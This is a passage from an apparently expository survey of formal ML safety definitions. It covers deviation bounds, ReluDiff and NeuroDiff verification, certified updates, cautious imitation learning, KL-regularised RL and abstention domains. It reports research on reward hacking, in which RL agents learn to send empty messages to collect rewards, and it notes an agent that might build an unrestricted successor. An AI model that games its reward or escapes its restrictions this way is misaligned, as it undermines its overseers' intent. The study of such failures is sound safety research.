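Wei and colleagues conclude that interpretability reduces the regret in estimating the maximum deviation. That conclusion depends on *v*, which they say can be, but isn't always, much larger for black boxes. If the deviation has one clear peak, *v* can be close to zero, and the black-box bound then shrinks faster than the bound for interpretable models. Both results are also upper bounds with unspecified constants, so a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller regret.

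A regret bound alone does not certify safety either, because the search returns a deviation that occurs at some input, which is a lower limit on the maximum, and a safety claim needs an upper limit. To get an upper limit from queries, the auditor must know how fast the outputs can change. Suppose there are two features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the deviation changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, where distance is the largest difference in any one feature. A grid of 100 points can put every input within 0.05 of a grid point in each feature, so the true maximum is at most 0.1 above the largest deviation on the grid. With ten features, a grid with the same spacing has ten billion points.

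The properties that make these calculations easy also differ somewhat from those that make a model easy to understand. Nobody can take in a linear model with 10,000 features at a glance, but finding its extremes over a box takes only 10,000 short steps. A deviation that is easy to calculate can also be large, as in the linear example with *a* up to 10. The results support the claim that a simple, known structure helps people find out how far a model can deviate from the reference, which is narrower than the general claim about safety.

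Explaining a black box with a simpler model would bring the same benefit only if the gap between the two had a known limit everywhere in *C*. By the triangle inequality, the black box's maximum deviation is at most the simple model's plus the largest such gap. Wei and colleagues knew of no explanation method that guarantees a limit on this gap, and proving one may be as hard as the original problem.

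### Bounding the difference between two neural networks

Wei and colleagues left neural networks to future work. In *ReluDiff* (2020), Paulsen, Wang and Wang had already tackled a related problem, which they call differential verification. Developers often compress a network so that it runs on a small device, for instance by storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. They test the compressed network on examples, but this cannot show that it stays close to the original on every input. Paulsen and his co-authors try to prove that

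|*f*(*x*) − *f*₀(*x*)| < ε for every *x* in a given region,

where *f*₀ is the original network. A successful proof makes ε an upper limit on the maximum deviation over that region.

Bounding each network's output separately and subtracting the bounds can greatly overestimate the maximum deviation, because this method does not use the fact that both networks receive the same input. Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1, the original network computes 2.1*x* and the compressed version computes 2*x*. The outputs range from −2.1 to 2.1 and from −2 to 2, so subtracting the ranges allows a difference of up to 4.1, although the true difference is at most 0.1. For the same reason, the leading tools for single networks could not prove that a network is equal to itself.

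ReluDiff follows the difference from layer to layer instead. If a neuron has the value *n*₀ in the original and *n* in the new network, and the weights on its outgoing connection are *w*₀ and *w*, the difference they pass on is

*wn* − *w*₀*n*₀ = *w*(*n* − *n*₀) + (*w* − *w*₀)*n*₀.

Both terms are small when the networks are similar. In the example, *n* and *n*₀ are both *x*, so the difference is (2 − 2.1)*x*, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1 as it should.

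ReLU units complicate this, because a unit may be on for some inputs in the region and off for others. The algorithm then has to approximate, and its errors grow in later layers. If the final bound exceeds ε, the algorithm checks whether any of a few sample inputs violates the limit. It then splits the region in two and starts again on each half.

Paulsen and colleagues tested this on 45 networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions, three that recognise handwritten digits and one that uses a phone's sensors to recognise activities such as walking. The compressed versions had 16-bit weights, and each proof had a time limit of 30 minutes. For digits, the table shows only the harder tests, in which every pixel could change by up to 3 levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

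| Task | Hidden neurons | Input region | ε | Proved | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 300 | Ranges of distance, angle and speed | 0.05 | 123 of 142 | 13 hours |
| Activities | 500 | Each of 561 inputs ±0.1 | 0.25 | 100 of 100 | 29 seconds |
| Digits | 300 | Each of 784 pixels ±3 | 1 | 100 of 100 | 29 seconds |
| Digits | 1,024 | Each of 784 pixels ±3 | 1 | 100 of 100 | 78 seconds |
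| Digits | 4,096 | Each of 784 pixels ±3 | 1 | 22 of 100 | 39 hours |

Including easier tests in which only three pixels could change, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 cases. No other tool proved more than 413.

Later the same year, *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tightened the approximations. When a ReLU unit may be on or off, ReluDiff bounds the difference with two fixed numbers, whereas NeuroDiff uses linear bounds that still depend on the inputs. NeuroDiff also gives some hidden neurons their own variables, so that errors can partly cancel in later layers. On a tiny example network with weights rounded to whole numbers, bounding each network separately gives a range of −21.83 to 21.12 for the difference. ReluDiff narrows the range to −3.11 to 2.56, and NeuroDiff to −1.65 to 1.18.

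NeuroDiff proved every aircraft case with ε at 0.05. With ε at 0.01, it left five cases unproved, compared with 52 for an improved version of ReluDiff. On the largest digit network, it handled changes of up to 6 levels in every pixel. When 24 pixels could take any value and the rest stayed fixed, it proved 99 of 100 cases, while the improved ReluDiff proved one.

### What a proof over a small region leaves open

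A change of 6 levels out of 255 is barely visible. Another person's handwriting would differ from every test image by much more than that in many pixels, so the proofs do not cover it. In Wei and colleagues' terms, the certification set consists of very small balls around familiar examples, but the maximum deviation is meant to reveal problems on unfamiliar inputs. The aircraft proofs come closer to this aim because they cover whole ranges of distance, angle and speed, which is much easier with 5 inputs than with 784.

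An upper limit over several regions also requires a proof in each of them. Proofs for 22 of 100 regions therefore do not establish a limit on the maximum deviation over all 100. The networks may still differ by no more than ε in the other 78 regions, since the bounds there may be too loose to prove it.

Both tools also require the two networks to have the same structure, and their bounds are tight only if the weights are similar. A hospital could use them to compare its 32-bit sepsis network with a 16-bit version, but not with an old risk score, which is the comparison Wei and colleagues had in mind.

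### Will both networks choose the same class?

A small deviation can change a classifier's answer, just as it can push a patient over a treatment threshold. If the original network scores cat at 2.0 and dog at 1.5, and compression can change each score by up to 0.3, the compressed network may output dog.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, prove that deciding whether two ReLU networks choose the same class throughout a region is coNP-complete. Earlier work had proved this for differences in scores. No known algorithm for a coNP-complete problem is fast on every input, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Exact answers are therefore impractical to compute for large networks in the worst case, though particular pairs may be easy.

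Their tool, VeryDiff, describes each neuron's possible values with a formula such as 3 + 2*e*₁ − *e*₂, which lies between 0 and 6 because *e*₁ and *e*₂ each range from −1 to 1. The two networks share these variables, so if a neuron's value is 3 + 2*e*₁ in one network and 3 + 1.9*e*₁ in the other, the difference is 0.1*e*₁. For differences in scores, VeryDiff's median speed-up over other tools was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons.

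Tracking differences did not help to prove that two networks choose the same class, and Teuber and colleagues argue that no better approximation would change this. The example with the cat suggests that this is because even a small difference between the networks could change the class when the leading scores are close, and a large region usually contains such inputs.

They therefore propose a weaker requirement, under which the networks must agree only where the original is confident. A tool can prove this over larger parts of the input space. VeryDiff certified 327% more cases than α,β-CROWN, a leading tool for single networks. On networks that classify sprays of particles at CERN, its median speed-up over α,β-CROWN was more than 300-fold.

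This requirement is practical for checking a compressed network, but weaker as a definition of safety. It allows the two networks' outputs to differ wherever the original has low confidence. It also forces the new network to repeat the original's mistakes wherever the original is confidently wrong, which Hein and colleagues proved can happen when a ReLU network is given inputs far from its training data. Teuber and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement relies on confidence and point to research on training calibrated networks. But a network calibrated on familiar inputs may not stay calibrated when the distribution shifts.

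### Certifying updates before anyone makes them

The methods so far fix two models and search over inputs. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes a set of inputs and searches over models. Its goal is to guarantee that a network will still do its old task well after any future training, whatever the new data.

Write θ for the network's current weights and *M*(θ, *S*) for the change that training on a new dataset *S* makes to them. The update method is δ-safe if, for every possible *S*,

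E[*L*(θ + *M*(θ, *S*), X, Y)] ≤ δ, with (X, Y) drawn from the old task's distribution.

*L* is the loss of the updated network on one case from the old task. In the experiments, the expected loss is the error rate, so δ = 0.10 means at least 90% accuracy on the old task.

The method gives each weight a range and looks for the widest ranges that keep the old error below δ for every combination of weights within them. Interval arithmetic, this time applied to ranges of weights, guarantees this bound. Developers can then train the network however they like and move any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end. If a weight may lie between 0.9 and 1.2 and training raises it to 1.5, they set it to 1.2.

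Since nobody knows the old distribution exactly, the certificate needs a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 separate test cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the worst-case error on those cases must be at most 16.1% to certify an error of at most 20%.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits two at a time, and a larger one on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Accuracy was generally competitive with methods that try to prevent forgetting without guaranteeing it. Training on two of the digit tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training. They also fine-tuned hate-speech classifiers on top of five language models. The classifiers kept substantial certified accuracy on the original data, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on the new data. However, these experiments trained only a final linear layer and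 kept the language models fixed.

The guarantee can leave the model little room to learn a second task. In one test with digits, accuracy on the second task was only 20% when the method looked for the widest ranges. It rose to 73% when the researchers used some data from that task to choose which weights to leave free, but a developer may not have such data in advance. Interval bounds also become looser in deep networks, so the early layers may have almost no freedom to change.

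A δ-safe update can still change many individual predictions, because the definition limits an average. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier has a 5% error rate and δ is 10%. An update could correct every old mistake and make new ones on another 10% of cases, reversing 15% of the predictions. Even one reversal would show up in the maximum deviation. The guarantee also covers only the old task's distribution. If the old patients were all adults, it does not limit how much an update may change the prediction for an infant.

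## Safety as keeping a trusted demonstrator's rare events rare

When someone acts on a model's predictions in sequence, small deviations at each input can still lead to a bad outcome, because each action changes the inputs that follow. Suppose a model sets the dose of a blood-pressure drug every hour by predicting what a doctor would choose. If it sets the noon dose slightly too high, the patient's blood pressure at one o'clock may be one that the doctor's patients never had. The model must then predict outside its training distribution, where its next error may be larger.

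This is imitation learning, which in its basic form is supervised prediction. The input *x* is the history of observations and actions so far, and the label *y* is the next action of a demonstrator, here the doctor. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. The doctor and the model both follow policies, so we can compare what happens when each chooses the actions. On this definition, the model is safe if disasters that would be very unlikely under the doctor's policy remain unlikely under the model's.

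### How errors compound

Suppose an imitator has a probability ε of a wrong action at each step, and never recovers after its first mistake. The chance that it has gone astray by step *t* is 1 − (1 − ε)^*t*, so the expected number of bad steps out of *H* is

Σ [1 − (1 − ε)^*t*], summed over *t* = 1, …, *H*.

This is roughly ε*H*²/2 when ε*H* is small. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses this reasoning to explain why imitation error can grow with the square of the number of steps. With ε = 0.001, the imitator spends on average about 5 steps astray in a run of 100, and about 368 in a run of 1,000. If it could recover from each mistake immediately, it would average only 0.1 and 1 steps astray, respectively.

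Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous, like a dose or a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error of common methods can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and that longer demonstrations do not prevent this. In the setting of *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), the error can grow as 2^*H* over *H* steps if the policy uses only the current state. Committing to *k* actions at a time reduces this to the order of (*k* + 1)^(*H*/*k*). For 20 steps and *k* = 5, this is a reduction from about a million to about 1,300.

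Another remedy is to let the imitator act, ask the expert what she would have done in the situations it reached, and retrain on her answers. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) proves that mistakes then grow only in proportion to the number of steps. But this guarantee assumes that the task can restart after a failure, which is possible when driving a simulated car but not when treating a patient.

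### A learner that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop the assumption of restarts. Their imitator learns while it acts, in four steps:

1. It begins with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts.
2. It ranks the models by weight, and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it.
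3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to act.

Here is an invented example with three models of the doctor, all of them kept because α is 0.05.

| Model | Weight | Raise dose | Keep dose | Lower dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
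| B | 0.3 | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| C | 0.1 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Imitator | | 10% | 40% | 0% |

The imitator asks the doctor half the time. It never lowers the dose by itself, because under one plausible model the doctor would never do so here.

Suppose the kept models include the correct one, and the doctor takes some action with probability *p*. The imitator takes that action by itself with probability at most *p*. It asks for help with probability *q*, and the doctor then takes the action with probability *p*. The action therefore occurs with probability at most (1 + *q*)·*p*, and the factors of 1 + *q* multiply over a sequence of steps. If *q* is 0.1 at each of ten steps, no sequence of events is more than 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as likely as it would be under the doctor alone. A disaster that has a one-in-a-million chance under the doctor alone stays below 2.6 in a million, even if nobody listed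 it as a disaster.

Whether this helps over a long run depends on how often the imitator asks. Write *w* for the prior weight of the correct model and *A* for the number of actions. Cohen and colleagues prove three main results:

- With probability at least 1 − α/*w*, the correct model is among those kept at every step.
- The expected sum of *q*³ over all time is at most *S* = *A*·(24/*w* + 12)/α³. Since this is finite, queries must become rare.
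- Take any event in the first *t* steps that has probability *p* under the demonstrator, and let *u* = *t*²*S*/(27*p*). The probability that it happens under the imitator while the correct model stays among those kept is at most

*t*²*S* / (log *u* − 3·log log(1 + *u*^(1/3)))³.

This limit goes to zero as *p* does, but extremely slowly, because *p* appears only inside logarithms. With two actions, *w* = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, *S* is about 5 quadrillion. The second result would then not rule out the imitator asking at every step for 5 quadrillion steps. The third would give a limit below 100%, even over a single step, only if the doctor's probability were less than one in 10^50,000. The simpler argument gives a much lower limit over short runs, since each step can at most double the probability.

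The theorems also require strong assumptions. The correct model of the demonstrator must be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. The demonstrator must always be available, and α must be well below *w*, whose value nobody knows. The third result also requires the environment to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

In a small simulation, the imitator did much better than the theory requires. It learnt to choose restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency, each of whom would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. It started with 531,441 candidate models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit. For these settings, *S* is about 10⁵⁰. But the candidates included the correct model by design, so the simulation does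 not show what happens when the correct model is missing.

### KL divergence as a measure of deviation

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one policy's probabilities are from another's:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(*a*)·ln(π(*a*)/β(*a*)), summed over actions or whole sequences of actions.

If an event has probability *p* under β, a policy that makes it certain has a divergence of at least ln(1/*p*) nats. If *p* is one in a billion, this minimum is 20.7 nats. If the event is impossible under β, any policy that gives it a positive probability has an infinite divergence.

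A limit on KL divergence must be tight to keep rare events rare. A limit of 10 nats still allows a policy to raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to about 52%, and a limit of 1 nat allows it to raise that probability to about 6%.

Developers of language models use KL divergence in this way. They train a base model by supervised learning to predict text that people wrote. They then train it further by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to earn more of a numerical reward. During this stage, they penalise the policy's KL divergence from the base model to try to stop the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward. But the base model only predicts how people behave.

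### Why closeness to a prediction is not enough

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that a policy can have a small KL divergence from a good predictive model of a trusted policy and an infinite KL divergence from the trusted policy itself. Suppose a doctor never gives a fatal dose, a predictive model of her assigns one a probability of 0.1%, and a new policy copies the model exactly. KL(doctor‖model) is only 0.001 and KL(new‖model) is zero, but KL(new‖doctor) is infinite. The argument for maximum deviation relied on the triangle inequality, which KL divergence does not satisfy. Training a predictor makes KL(doctor‖model) small, but we can infer little from that about policies that seek out the model's errors.

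The problem is worst in unfamiliar situations, where a careful predictor should be uncertain. If a doctor would take some disastrous action with probability one in a billion, a policy that is certain to take it has a KL divergence of 20.7 nats from hers. A predictor that has never seen her in such a situation may reasonably put the probability at one in a thousand. The same policy's divergence from the predictor is then only 6.9 nats, which is within a limit of 10 nats.

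Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an ideal Bayesian predictor, which considers every computable model and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Let *E* be an event that has never happened before.

1. For each model that fits the data, there is a twin that makes the same predictions until *E* happens and then predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward.
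2. The twin's program is longer by some number Δ of bits, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Since *E* has never happened, the data cannot distinguish the two, and the ratio of their weights stays the same.
4. Once *E* happens, the predictor therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−Δ), and a policy can adopt it at a cost of at most Δ·ln 2 nats.

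If Δ is 100, the penalty is at most 69 nats, however long the behaviour lasts. Δ depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the reward, the event and a number that combines the desired reward with the predictor's probability for the history so far. It does not depend on whether the demonstrators ever behaved like this. More data helps only when it includes simple events that had not happened before, and the complexity of the simplest event that has still not happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

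The theorem is about an ideal that no computer can run, and it implies danger only if policies with nearly maximal reward are dangerous. One reader of the LessWrong post by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues replied that wherever past rewards are a good guide to future rewards, past behaviour is probably a good guide to future behaviour. Another answered that rewards generalise further, since we can reward a cure for malaria without knowing the steps that lead to it. The second reader seems right about such cases, which are also where a policy can gain the most reward by departing from human behaviour.

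### The silent teacher

To see whether real models have this weakness, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the base policy. After each of the student's replies, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive another model judged the reply. The researchers capped the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

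The agents learnt to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so exchanging blank messages collected many rewards quickly. The agent with a 20-nat budget also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. It used much of its budget to start the pattern and little to continue it. The 10-nat agent sent empty messages less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred Mixtral's original teacher to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

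Making an event certain requires a KL divergence of 10 nats if its original probability is about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 human conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. They infer that the agent's behaviour was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's. This is a plausible guess, but they did not measure it, and the 10-nat agent was not always silent. The experiment shows more clearly that a small KL budget allows a large and lasting change in behaviour. It does not test the theorem's claim that high-reward behaviour tends to be simple, because silence is simple for reasons peculiar to this reward.

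The agent's search for reward causes the problem here, since Mixtral alone would rarely produce such conversations. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend pure imitation by rejecting six arguments that an advanced supervised learner trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction.

### A more cautious reference

The proposed alternative is to measure KL divergence from the imitator that asks for help. As long as the correct model is among those it keeps, it never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Lower probabilities in the denominator can only raise the divergence, so

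KL(π‖cautious imitator) ≥ KL(π‖demonstrator).

Any policy within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the demonstrator. Taking the disastrous action, which has probability one in a billion, still requires a divergence of at least 20.7 nats, whatever the other models predict.

The drawback is that the kept models may disagree so much that no policy stays within the limit, and the agent must then ask for help. Nobody has a practical way to compute such an imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate it, but they would not rely on one where catastrophe is possible without strong reason to think it covered all the relevant models.

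*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the reward model instead. A KL penalty greatly improved policies trained on an ordinary reward model, but policies trained on a pessimistic one did better without the penalty. These policies performed well despite their large KL divergence from the base model, so such divergence is not always a sign of harm.

### Bounding the probability of harm

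The upper bound on harm in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* uses the same ranking, applied to theories about the world instead of models of a demonstrator. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the correct theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any kept theory.

Suppose a system assigns weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to three theories, under which the risk of a treatment is 1%, 2% and 30%. The weighted average is 1.7%. With α = 0.01, the system keeps all three theories and the bound is 30%. With α = 0.05, it drops the third theory and the bound falls to 2%. If the third theory is correct, only the 30% bound is valid.

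The proof relies on the fact that Bayesian updating is unlikely to reduce the correct theory's weight very far. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weight never drops below δ times its starting value. For example, if it starts at 1%, there is at least a 95% chance that it never falls below 0.05%. This holds even if the data are not independent draws from one distribution, which matters when an agent's own actions affect what it sees next.

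The paper tests the bound using a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm's average reward depends on ten known features and on a hidden string of ten bits, so there are 1,024 theories, one for each possible string. A reward above a threshold makes the machine explode, which ends the game, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. Before each of up to 25 moves, a guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated risk of explosion is too high.

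Over 10,000 games, guardrails with a small α prevented most explosions, but they blocked almost every arm and the agent earned little. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. Intermediate values gave results similar to those of a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions, and neither approach was consistently better. For large α, the supposed upper bound usually underestimated the risk of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding.

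This does not contradict the theorem, which gives no guarantee once α exceeds about 0.001, because each theory starts with a weight of 1/1,024. But this does suggest that the values of α that carry a guarantee may be too cautious to be useful, even in a problem this small. A real system would also need a definition of harm, a way to search a very large space of theories, and protection against an agent that learns to exploit errors in the risk estimates.

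### Later work on asking for help

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make a reward-seeking agent cautious. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −*L*. Whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor acts instead. If the agent assigns probability *r* to receiving rewards of −*L* from now on, its expected value is at most 1 − (*L* + 1)·*r*. With *L* = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough to give the mentor control.

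An ideal Bayesian agent can never rule out that something new will bring disaster, so new events trigger the handover to a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent will never cause an event before a mentor does if *L* is at least 2^(*K* + *C*), where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and *C* is a constant. The agent also learns to perform about as well as its best mentor, while the share of steps on which it hands over control shrinks towards zero. But each extra bit of *K* doubles the required *L*, the ideal agent is not computable, and the rule blocks beneficial new events along with harmful ones. The agent might also build a successor that lacks these restrictions and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

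Other researchers avoid Bayesian methods, which are hard to compute in complex settings. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead assumes that an action the mentor would take for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. It proves that, even under this assumption, any algorithm that asks for help ever more rarely is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the usual sense, an algorithm can ask ever more rarely while its total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, approaches zero.

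*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to agents that must also earn reward and can never start again. Apart from constants, the agent's average shortfall per step over *T* steps shrinks as *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)), where *n* is the number of input features. To halve the shortfall, the agent needs 16 times as many steps with one feature and about 4 million times as many with ten.

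## Declaring a domain of use and abstaining outside it

Engineers often limit what a model has to get right by stating which inputs it is meant for and refusing to use it on any others. This is simpler than asking a mentor for help, which serves the same purpose. If *A* is the stated set of inputs, the system returns *f*(*x*) when *x* is in *A* and otherwise abstains, passing the case to a person or a fallback.

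The safety claim then covers only *A*, and it can use any of the earlier definitions. A hospital might claim that the model's error rate is at most 3% for patients in *A*, or that its predictions for them differ from the old risk score by at most 0.05. If *A* contains only adults, the model's prediction for an infant may be absurd, but nobody will act on it.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that no method can guarantee good predictions under arbitrary distribution shifts unless it makes structural assumptions or abstains on some inputs.

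### Coverage and selective risk

A system that abstains has two measures of performance. Write *g*(*x*) = 1 if it accepts an input and 0 if it abstains. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define

coverage = E[*g*(X)],

selective risk = E[*L*(*f*(X), Y)·*g*(X)] / E[*g*(X)].

Coverage is the share of cases the model handles, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases.

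Suppose a model is wrong about 2% of a hospital's 900 familiar cases and 40% of its 100 unfamiliar ones. It makes 18 + 40 = 58 errors, an error rate of 5.8%. A rule then refers 80 unfamiliar and 45 familiar cases to doctors. If the referred cases are typical of their groups, the model makes about 17 errors on the remaining 855 familiar cases and 8 on the remaining 20 unfamiliar ones. Selective risk is about 25/875, or 2.9%, and coverage is 87.5%.

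A perfect rule would refer the 58 wrong predictions first and leave no errors at this coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the shortfall from this ideal the selective-classification gap, which is 2.9 percentage points here. They find that recalibrating a model's confidence, for example by temperature scaling, does little to close the gap because it rarely changes how the predictions rank by confidence.

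Developers can choose the threshold so that selective risk stays below a target. Geifman and El-Yaniv rank labelled cases by confidence and search for a threshold at which a statistical upper bound on the error rate among accepted cases meets the target. For a CIFAR-10 network that was wrong about 6.5% of the time, they set a target of at most 1% error, to be met with 99.9% probability. On separate test images, coverage was 79% and the error rate among accepted images was 0.92%.

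That guarantee requires future cases to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. In the hospital example, suppose the share of unfamiliar patients rises to half, and the rule still accepts 95% of familiar cases and 20% of unfamiliar ones. Among 1,000 patients, it accepts 475 familiar cases, with 9.5 expected errors, and 100 unfamiliar cases, with 40 expected errors. Selective risk rises from 2.9% to 8.6%, although neither the model nor the rule has changed.

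### Ambiguity and novelty

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons to abstain. Ambiguity rejection applies where the model cannot recover the right answer even though it has training data. The inputs may not determine the answer, as when only half of the patients with certain readings develop sepsis, or the model class may be too simple for the true relationship, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. Novelty rejection applies where an input is too unlike the training examples.

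Ambiguous and novel cases need different remedies. More data of the same kind will not settle an ambiguous case, and a doctor who sees only the same readings can do no better than the model. She needs to order another test or examine the patient. For a novel case, training data from the new region would help, and a doctor may already have treated many such patients.

Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that examines each input before it reaches the model. The filter works with any model, but developers typically use it only to detect novel inputs, because it doesn't use the model's prediction. A rule that uses the model's output can also detect ambiguous inputs.

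Using one confidence threshold to detect both ambiguous and novel inputs is risky. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that distance from a classifier's decision boundary indicates ambiguity well where training examples are plentiful, because the boundary runs through the region where the classes overlap. Distance is a poor guide where there are no examples, as Varshney warned. In the earlier two-class model with training inputs between −2 and 2, a confidence threshold would accept an input of 10 before any input in that range, so rejecting it requires a separate check for novelty.

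### How different fields draw the boundary

Researchers in several fields have developed their own versions of a declared domain.

| Field | Name | What it is based on | Who or what sets the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Applicability domain | Structure, properties and mechanism of a chemical | The model's developers, by any valid method |
| Ecology | Area of applicability | Distance to the nearest training example | Distances among the training examples |
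| Vehicles and aircraft | Operational design domain | Conditions such as road type, weather and speed | Engineers, from the intended use |

Chemists use models to predict properties such as toxicity from a substance's structure. Under the OECD's validation principles (2004), a model submitted to regulators should come with "a defined domain of applicability". The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) describes this as the range of chemical structures and responses for which the model makes predictions with a given reliability. The domain might combine limits on physical properties with a list of chemical classes. A substance from an excluded class is outside the domain even if all its properties are within the limits, and regulators should normally disregard the model's prediction for it. For a substance near the edge, they weigh other evidence, such as how well the model predicts similar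 substances.

Ecologists have a more automatic method. They train models on field samples and then map, say, soil properties across a continent, including regions where nobody took samples. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, compute a dissimilarity index for each place on the map:

1. Standardise each input variable and multiply it by its importance in the model.
2. Find the distance from the new place to the nearest training example, measured in these variables rather than in kilometres.
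3. Divide by the average distance between training examples.

If the nearest example is 2.46 away and the average distance is 2.29, the index is 1.07.

The threshold is based on the same index, computed for the training examples. Cross-validation splits these examples into groups and tests the model on each group after training it on the others, so each example's distance is measured to the nearest example in another group. A place belongs to the area of applicability if its index is no higher than the 95th percentile of the training values. The version published in 2021 uses a different cut-off, which *waywiser* (2023) gives as the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. If the middle half of the training values runs from 0.1 to 0.3, this cut-off is 0.6.

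For self-driving cars, the operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as motorways in daylight without snow. Aviation has adopted the term for machine learning. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says that developers must define such a domain for the part of a system that contains the learned model. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) base the domain on the data the model may receive, which differs from the usual approach for cars.

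An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work, while an area of applicability is the set in which the training data give some reason to expect that it will. A car on a sunny motorway is inside its operational design domain even if it meets a type of ambulance that was absent from its training images. Developers therefore need to check that their data cover the domain they declare.

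### Do errors rise outside the boundary?

Meyer and Pebesma tested their method on 972 simulated prediction tasks based on the climate of Europe, in which they knew the true value everywhere. In one task, a random forest trained on 50 places predicted a quantity between 0 and 1. Its root mean square error was 0.08 in cross-validation. On the map, it was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it. The index correlated at 0.71 with the size of the error, while disagreement among the forest's trees showed a quite different pattern from the true errors.

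These simulations favour the method. The input variables fully determined the simulated quantity, so most errors came from gaps in the data. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relationship in noisier tasks. They also chose the 95% threshold because it made the error inside the area match the cross-validation error across these same simulations.

In another of their tests, the same 500 training samples, grouped in 50 clusters, supported two valid claims about accuracy. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests the model on places close to its training examples, estimated an error of 0.021 and gave a small area of applicability. Leaving out whole clusters estimated an error of 0.039 and gave a much larger area. The true errors inside the two areas were 0.024 and 0.043, close to the estimates. A developer can therefore promise high accuracy in a small domain or lower accuracy in a large one, so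 an error rate is hard to interpret unless its domain is also stated.

On real data, the boundary works better for groups of predictions than for single ones. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, estimated the density of training examples around each material and set a threshold on it. They counted a prediction as good if its error was smaller than the typical error from always predicting the average. For a random forest on diffusion data, 57% of all test predictions were good, and 96% of those inside the boundary were. For steel strength, the best threshold they found accepted almost everything, so the share of good predictions stayed at 64%. But when they grouped the steel predictions by density and judged each group by its average error, the boundary separated good groups from bad ones perfectly.

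The error on a single prediction is partly luck, since a model may predict well for an unusual material and badly for an ordinary one. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) stresses that accuracy follows applicability domain measures only on average. *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory Provide Efficient Geometry-Aware Measures* (2026) found distance to the nearest training molecule only modestly useful for predicting error.

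### What laws and standards ask

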